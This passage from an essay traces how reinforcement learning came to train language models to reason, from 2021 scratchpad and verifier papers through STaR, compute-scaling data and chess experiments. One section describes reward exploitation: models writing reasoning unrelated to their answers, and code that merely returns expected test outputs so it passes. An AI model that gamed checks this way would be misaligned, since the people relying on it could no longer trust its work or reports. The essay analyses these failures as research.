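Gwern, Kokotajlo and Cotra all put pretraining before RL, but none of them described a model that learns to reason in writing by having a program check its answers. They also said little about how much compute RL would need compared with pretraining. In 2021, researchers working on school arithmetic and a board game published several of the missing parts, mostly without predicting anything about general AI.

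### Showing the working

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had a language model write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before answering, so that it could use more computation on harder problems. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models trained to give only the answer failed completely on the longer sums, even with a billion parameters. Models trained to write out their steps in a scratchpad before answering did steadily better as they got larger. Retraining these scratchpad models to answer directly brought no significant benefit, so the models had to write the steps when they answered, not just see them during training.

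In a harder test, a model with about 137 billion parameters had to predict the output of short Python programs. It wrote each line the computer would run, and the value of every variable afterwards, on its scratchpad. After training on a few hundred programs, it got 5.1% of the tasks right, half the score of a model that answered directly. The researchers then had the model write thousands more programs, ran them to get the true steps, and trained on those. The scratchpad score rose to 17.3%, while direct answering fell to 5.1%. Adding examples from other collections raised the scratchpad score to 26.6%.

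In all these experiments, people or programs had supplied the correct steps. Near the end of the paper, Nye and colleagues say that doing without them is "a clear next step". They suggest RL in which "models would be rewarded for correctly answering questions", and hope that using a scratchpad would be a transferable skill. This proposal is closer to R1-Zero than anything else from before 2022 in this comparison, because a pretrained language model would learn by RL, be rewarded for correct answers, and work out for itself what to write before answering.

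The suggestion was only a few sentences long, with no experiment, date or claim about where it would lead. It also made the mistake of setting the reward inversely proportional to the number of scratchpad tokens, so a right answer after 100 tokens would earn ten times as much as one after 1,000. Like the speed bonus that Cotra suggested in 2022, this would have discouraged the long attempts that R1-Zero learned to write.

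Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had found another use for written working a month earlier, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 math problems that take two to eight steps each and that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve. GPT-3 did badly on them. Extrapolating from models of different sizes, the researchers estimated that a model trained with fine-tuning alone would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

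They therefore fine-tuned a model briefly on human solutions and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. A program marked each one by its final answer, and a second network, the verifier, learned to predict those marks. On a new problem, the model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters. When a 6-billion-parameter model had to give its answer without written working, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

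Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI combined written reasoning and automatic answer checks in one system three years before o1. But the verifier only picked among finished solutions, and the model that wrote them never learned from the verifier's choices, so the method fails the second test. Kokotajlo had predicted in August 2021 that notes-to-self would disappoint, and by the end of November both of these papers had provided evidence against this.

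### Learning from its own successes

The model did learn from its own reasoning in work that came out in March 2022, later than the cut-off and in the same month as InstructGPT. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a pretrained model of 6 billion parameters, and repeated four steps:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write out its reasoning and an answer to each of several thousand questions.
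2. Keep the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For the questions it got wrong, reveal the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Keep the successful attempts, with the hint removed.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and use the result to begin the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues showed how close this is to RL. Their training approximately follows the formula

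change in weights ∝ sum over attempts of 1[right answer] × ∇ log p(reasoning and answer | question)

The last term is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make an attempt more likely. The factor 1[right answer] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts don't affect the update. DeepSeek's GRPO instead trains the model to make wrong attempts less likely.

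On a test of common sense, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it reasoned from the examples alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning to give direct answers. The loop raised its score to 72.5%, almost level with a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. On GSM8K, the score rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%. The loop failed with the older and smaller GPT-2, even on arithmetic, because the model gave too few right answers to learn from. The researchers concluded that the starting model must be big enough to already reason a little, a condition that DeepSeek's small base models later failed to meet.

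The loop passes the first, second, fourth and fifth tests. Polu and Sutskever's theorem prover had learned from its own checked proofs in 2020, but those proofs were in a formal language. Zelikman and colleagues needed only questions with known answers, which are much easier to find. They thought the approach could work across many domains but did not forecast that anyone would scale it up.

### Buying skill with thinking time

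OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two graphs, one showing that scores rose with more training and the other that they rose with more time to think. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) had already measured how more of one could make up for less of the other. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. He chose Hex because he could make it harder by enlarging the board, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Training all the networks took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

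Like AlphaZero, Jones's programs searched through possible continuations before each move. He found that a program trained with ten times as much computing could play as well with about a fifteenth as much computing in the search. By that rule, a network with a hundredth of the training could play as well as another if it examined about 225 times as many positions.

This surprised him, because he had expected improving play to take much less computation during a game than in training. He explained that computation during play has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might face. The same reasoning applies to a company with one hard mathematics problem to solve.

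But Hex has exact rules, so a program can compute exactly where a line of play leads. A language model that writes out a chain of reasoning has no such simulator, and Jones did not say that the exchange would hold for language. In April 2021 his result was a good reason to take thinking time seriously, but only the scratchpad experiments suggested how a language model might use it.

### Why checked answers are harder to exploit

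Any reward model will give some bad answers high scores. Cobbe and colleagues found that letting their verifier choose among more solutions improved performance up to about 400 solutions, after which performance began to fall. They attributed the decline to bad solutions that the verifier scored highly.

Suppose that one solution in 1,000 is wrong but gets the top score. The chance of meeting at least one is

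1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10% among 100 solutions

1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 96% among 3,200

RL makes the problem worse, because each mistaken reward makes similar solutions more likely. At the same rate, thousands of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have been wrongly rewarded. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this problem is why DeepSeek did not use reward models to score either final answers or individual steps in R1-Zero's reasoning tasks. A program that checks whether the final answer is 77 gives no credit for 78, whatever text comes before it. Its rewards stay accurate as the model changes, so developers can train for much longer. Checkable rewards therefore help make a large RL stage possible, and a forecaster who expected most of the reward to come from human judgement had less reason to expect RL to grow.

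But the program checks only what its author wrote it to check. A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, as both Cobbe's and Zelikman's teams noticed. If a model can solve 30% of the questions on a five-choice test and guesses the rest, it will guess right on another 14%, so almost a third of the reasoning it gets rewarded for is worthless. When Zelikman's team made their model's attempts more random to collect more successes, its arithmetic scratchpads turned into nonsense that still sometimes ended in the right sum.

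A model can also learn to write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on chess. Fine-tuning it to name the best move, followed by RL, gave the strongest play, but the reasoning it wrote didn't match the moves it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves gave comparable play with reasoning that matched the moves.

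Another weakness of software tests is that they cover only some cases, so a program that just returns the expected output for each tested input will pass. Many kinds of work have no test at all. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, reported in *Grok 4* (2025), published when it released the model of that name, that it had extended its checkable training data from mainly mathematics and code to "many more domains". Complex real-world problems were still among the things it planned to try next.

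The clearest examples of a checkable reward in the texts from before 2022 are GPT-f's proof checker and Nye's suggestion. Cotra listed automated rewards in 2022 but gave people the essential role. None of the long forecasts predicted that AI would advance fastest where a computer can check the result.

### How big did the cherry get?

The forecasters did not say what share of the computing RL would use, and companies still seldom publish it. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU hours for each stage of training R1's base model and the chatbot DeepSeek made from it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) collects figures for several later models. The only figure from 2026 is second-hand and comes from a company blog post, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

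| Model | Computing spent on RL | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | At most 0.2% of pretraining (5,000 GPU-hours for everything after it, against 2.66 million) | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% of pretraining (100,000 GPU-hours) | Khatri and colleagues |
| o3, 2025 | More than ten times o1's | Khatri and colleagues |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | "At pretraining scale", on more than ten times the computing used before | xAI |
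| Composer 1.5, 2026 | More than the pretraining of its base model | Digital Applied |

R1-Zero's RL was thus at least 20 times as large as V3's but still small next to pretraining. Two more tenfold increases from that level would make RL almost four times as large as pretraining, if pretraining stayed the same size. Grok 4's RL was ten times as large as Grok 3's, as *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (Palazzolo) also reported. The phrase "at pretraining scale" suggests that the two stages had become comparable in size, but xAI gave no ratio.

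Cursor made its coding model Composer 1.5 by increasing RL 20-fold on the same pretrained base. One specialised model isn't enough evidence for the conclusion Digital Applied draws from it, that RL and other later training now exceed pretraining at the leading laboratories. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that the laboratories were "laser focused" on increasing RL. The laboratories are clearly moving towards more RL, but the current ratio of RL to pretraining for the largest models isn't public.

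OpenAI had announced that direction in a talk by its researcher Dan Roberts at an investors' event, which Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025) dates to 2 May. Roberts showed LeCun's slide and then, as a joke, his own version, in which a gigantic RL cherry crushes a cake of the usual size. According to a Chinese transcript, *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), his bar chart of compute showed GPT-4o with pretraining only, o1 with a little RL, o3 with somewhat more, and a later model in which RL dwarfs everything else. He said the bars were schematic but showed the right direction, and he described the view as contrarian.

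The size of Roberts's cherry represents the compute used for RL, whereas the size of LeCun's represented the information RL provides. Even if RL used a hundred times as many attempts as R1-Zero did, its right-or-wrong rewards would contain at most 530 million bits, compared with roughly 250 trillion in the pretraining data by the same generous way of counting. Roberts's giant cherry is therefore evidence against LeCun's expectation that a task would need few trials, but not against his figures for information.

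How far can developers enlarge RL before it stops paying? Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that its scores followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of RL computing C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 21%, A is 61% and B is 1. The model reaches 41% at C_mid and about 57% with ten times as much computing. Another tenfold increase adds about three points, bringing it to just under 61%.

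The curve made large runs predictable. A fit to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely matched the second half. Some choices that sound minor raised the ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer lifted it from 52% to 61%. Many popular refinements only brought the model to the same ceiling sooner. The researchers also cut off reasoning that ran too long, to keep training stable, which is a somewhat different use for a length limit from the one Nye and colleagues had in mind.

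The ceiling depends on the model and the set of problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that a larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much RL compute. A company that wants to keep spending on RL therefore also needs better base models or new tasks.

### Does RL teach anything new?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, disputes the obvious reading of R1-Zero's gain in mathematics, that it learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They measure pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two questions shows how much the choice of k can matter.

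| | Question A | Question B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made this model four times as good on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve question B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The RL-trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models matched or overtook them when each had many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could teach it new reasoning.

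If they are right, RL mostly sharpens what pretraining provides. But a solution that a base model "could produce" may be too rare to be useful in practice. If a task has 100 steps and every one has to go right, a model that gets 90% of steps right completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets 99% right completes it 37% of the time. The first model is capable of each step, but without a way to check its attempts, nobody could pick out the one that succeeded. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes a stronger claim, that RL enables some tasks that no amount of thinking time made possible before, though it also calls the data on RL scaling thin.

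Other researchers dispute the finding itself. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues for RL that presents problems in a planned order. Khatri and colleagues had found that such an order mainly affected how fast a model improved and had little effect on its ceiling, but they measured average success, not the range of problems a model can ever solve.

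### The whole recipe on a chessboard

Most of these studies start from a finished language model, whose pretraining nobody can repeat with variations. Shen, Li and colleagues avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) by running every stage themselves, on chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in games between people. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations, in chess moves instead of English, before choosing one. Finally, they used GRPO to train 36 combinations of model and pretraining on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

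Their results fit a simple law:

score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is the computing spent on RL and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term sets the level, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 is a perfect match. The value of g also rose with the amount of pretraining data, so better-pretrained models started higher and improved faster.

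Pretraining loss predicted scores after a lot of RL better than it predicted scores just before RL. One would expect this if, as the blogger nost argued in 2021, a pretrained model contains more knowledge than its outputs show.

But more pretraining was not always the best use of compute. When a model of 20 million parameters was scored on a single attempt, the best share of compute for RL grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. With 16 attempts, larger models gained almost nothing from RL and often did better with more pretraining, consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings.

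Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL only sharpens the model's existing preferences. Pure sharpening would raise each move's probability to some power α above 1 and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With α = 3, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% become 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The most likely move always stays the most likely, so a model that preferred a wrong move could never come to prefer the right one. The actual changes fitted this rule only moderately well. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened right moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a right move from below 5% into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong one.

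These rescued moves count against pure sharpening, but they are compatible with Yue's claim about what a base model can produce. In the chess paper, "nearly absent" means rare on a single attempt, but Yue and colleagues allow a great many attempts. A move with a probability of 4% will turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time.

It is surprising that RL depends so much on pretraining in chess, since AlphaZero learned the game from random play. But AlphaZero had an opponent at its own level and a search that improved its moves, while the models in this study got a single reward for a complete solution. The study therefore shows only how this kind of RL, which is the kind developers use for language models, builds on pretraining. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics text and stopped pretraining at different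 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Whether the pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger is unknown.

On the question of where a model's ability comes from, this evidence favours those who stressed pretraining. The chess models support Gwern's case for prediction, because small differences in their loss predicted how well they would later solve puzzles. They count against "Reward is enough", which predicted that prior knowledge would play only a limited part.

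Kokotajlo and Cotra expected RL to supply the planning that pretrained models lacked, but those models seem to have had much of it already, in unreliable form. They were more accurate about the size of the RL stage. Both expected RL to make up a large part of training, and in the chess experiments the best share of the budget for RL grew with the budget, as it has at the companies. Jang hoped to do without RL, and he had a good case where someone could make many attempts and check them all. But a user who asks once and needs a correct answer gets far more from the model that had RL.
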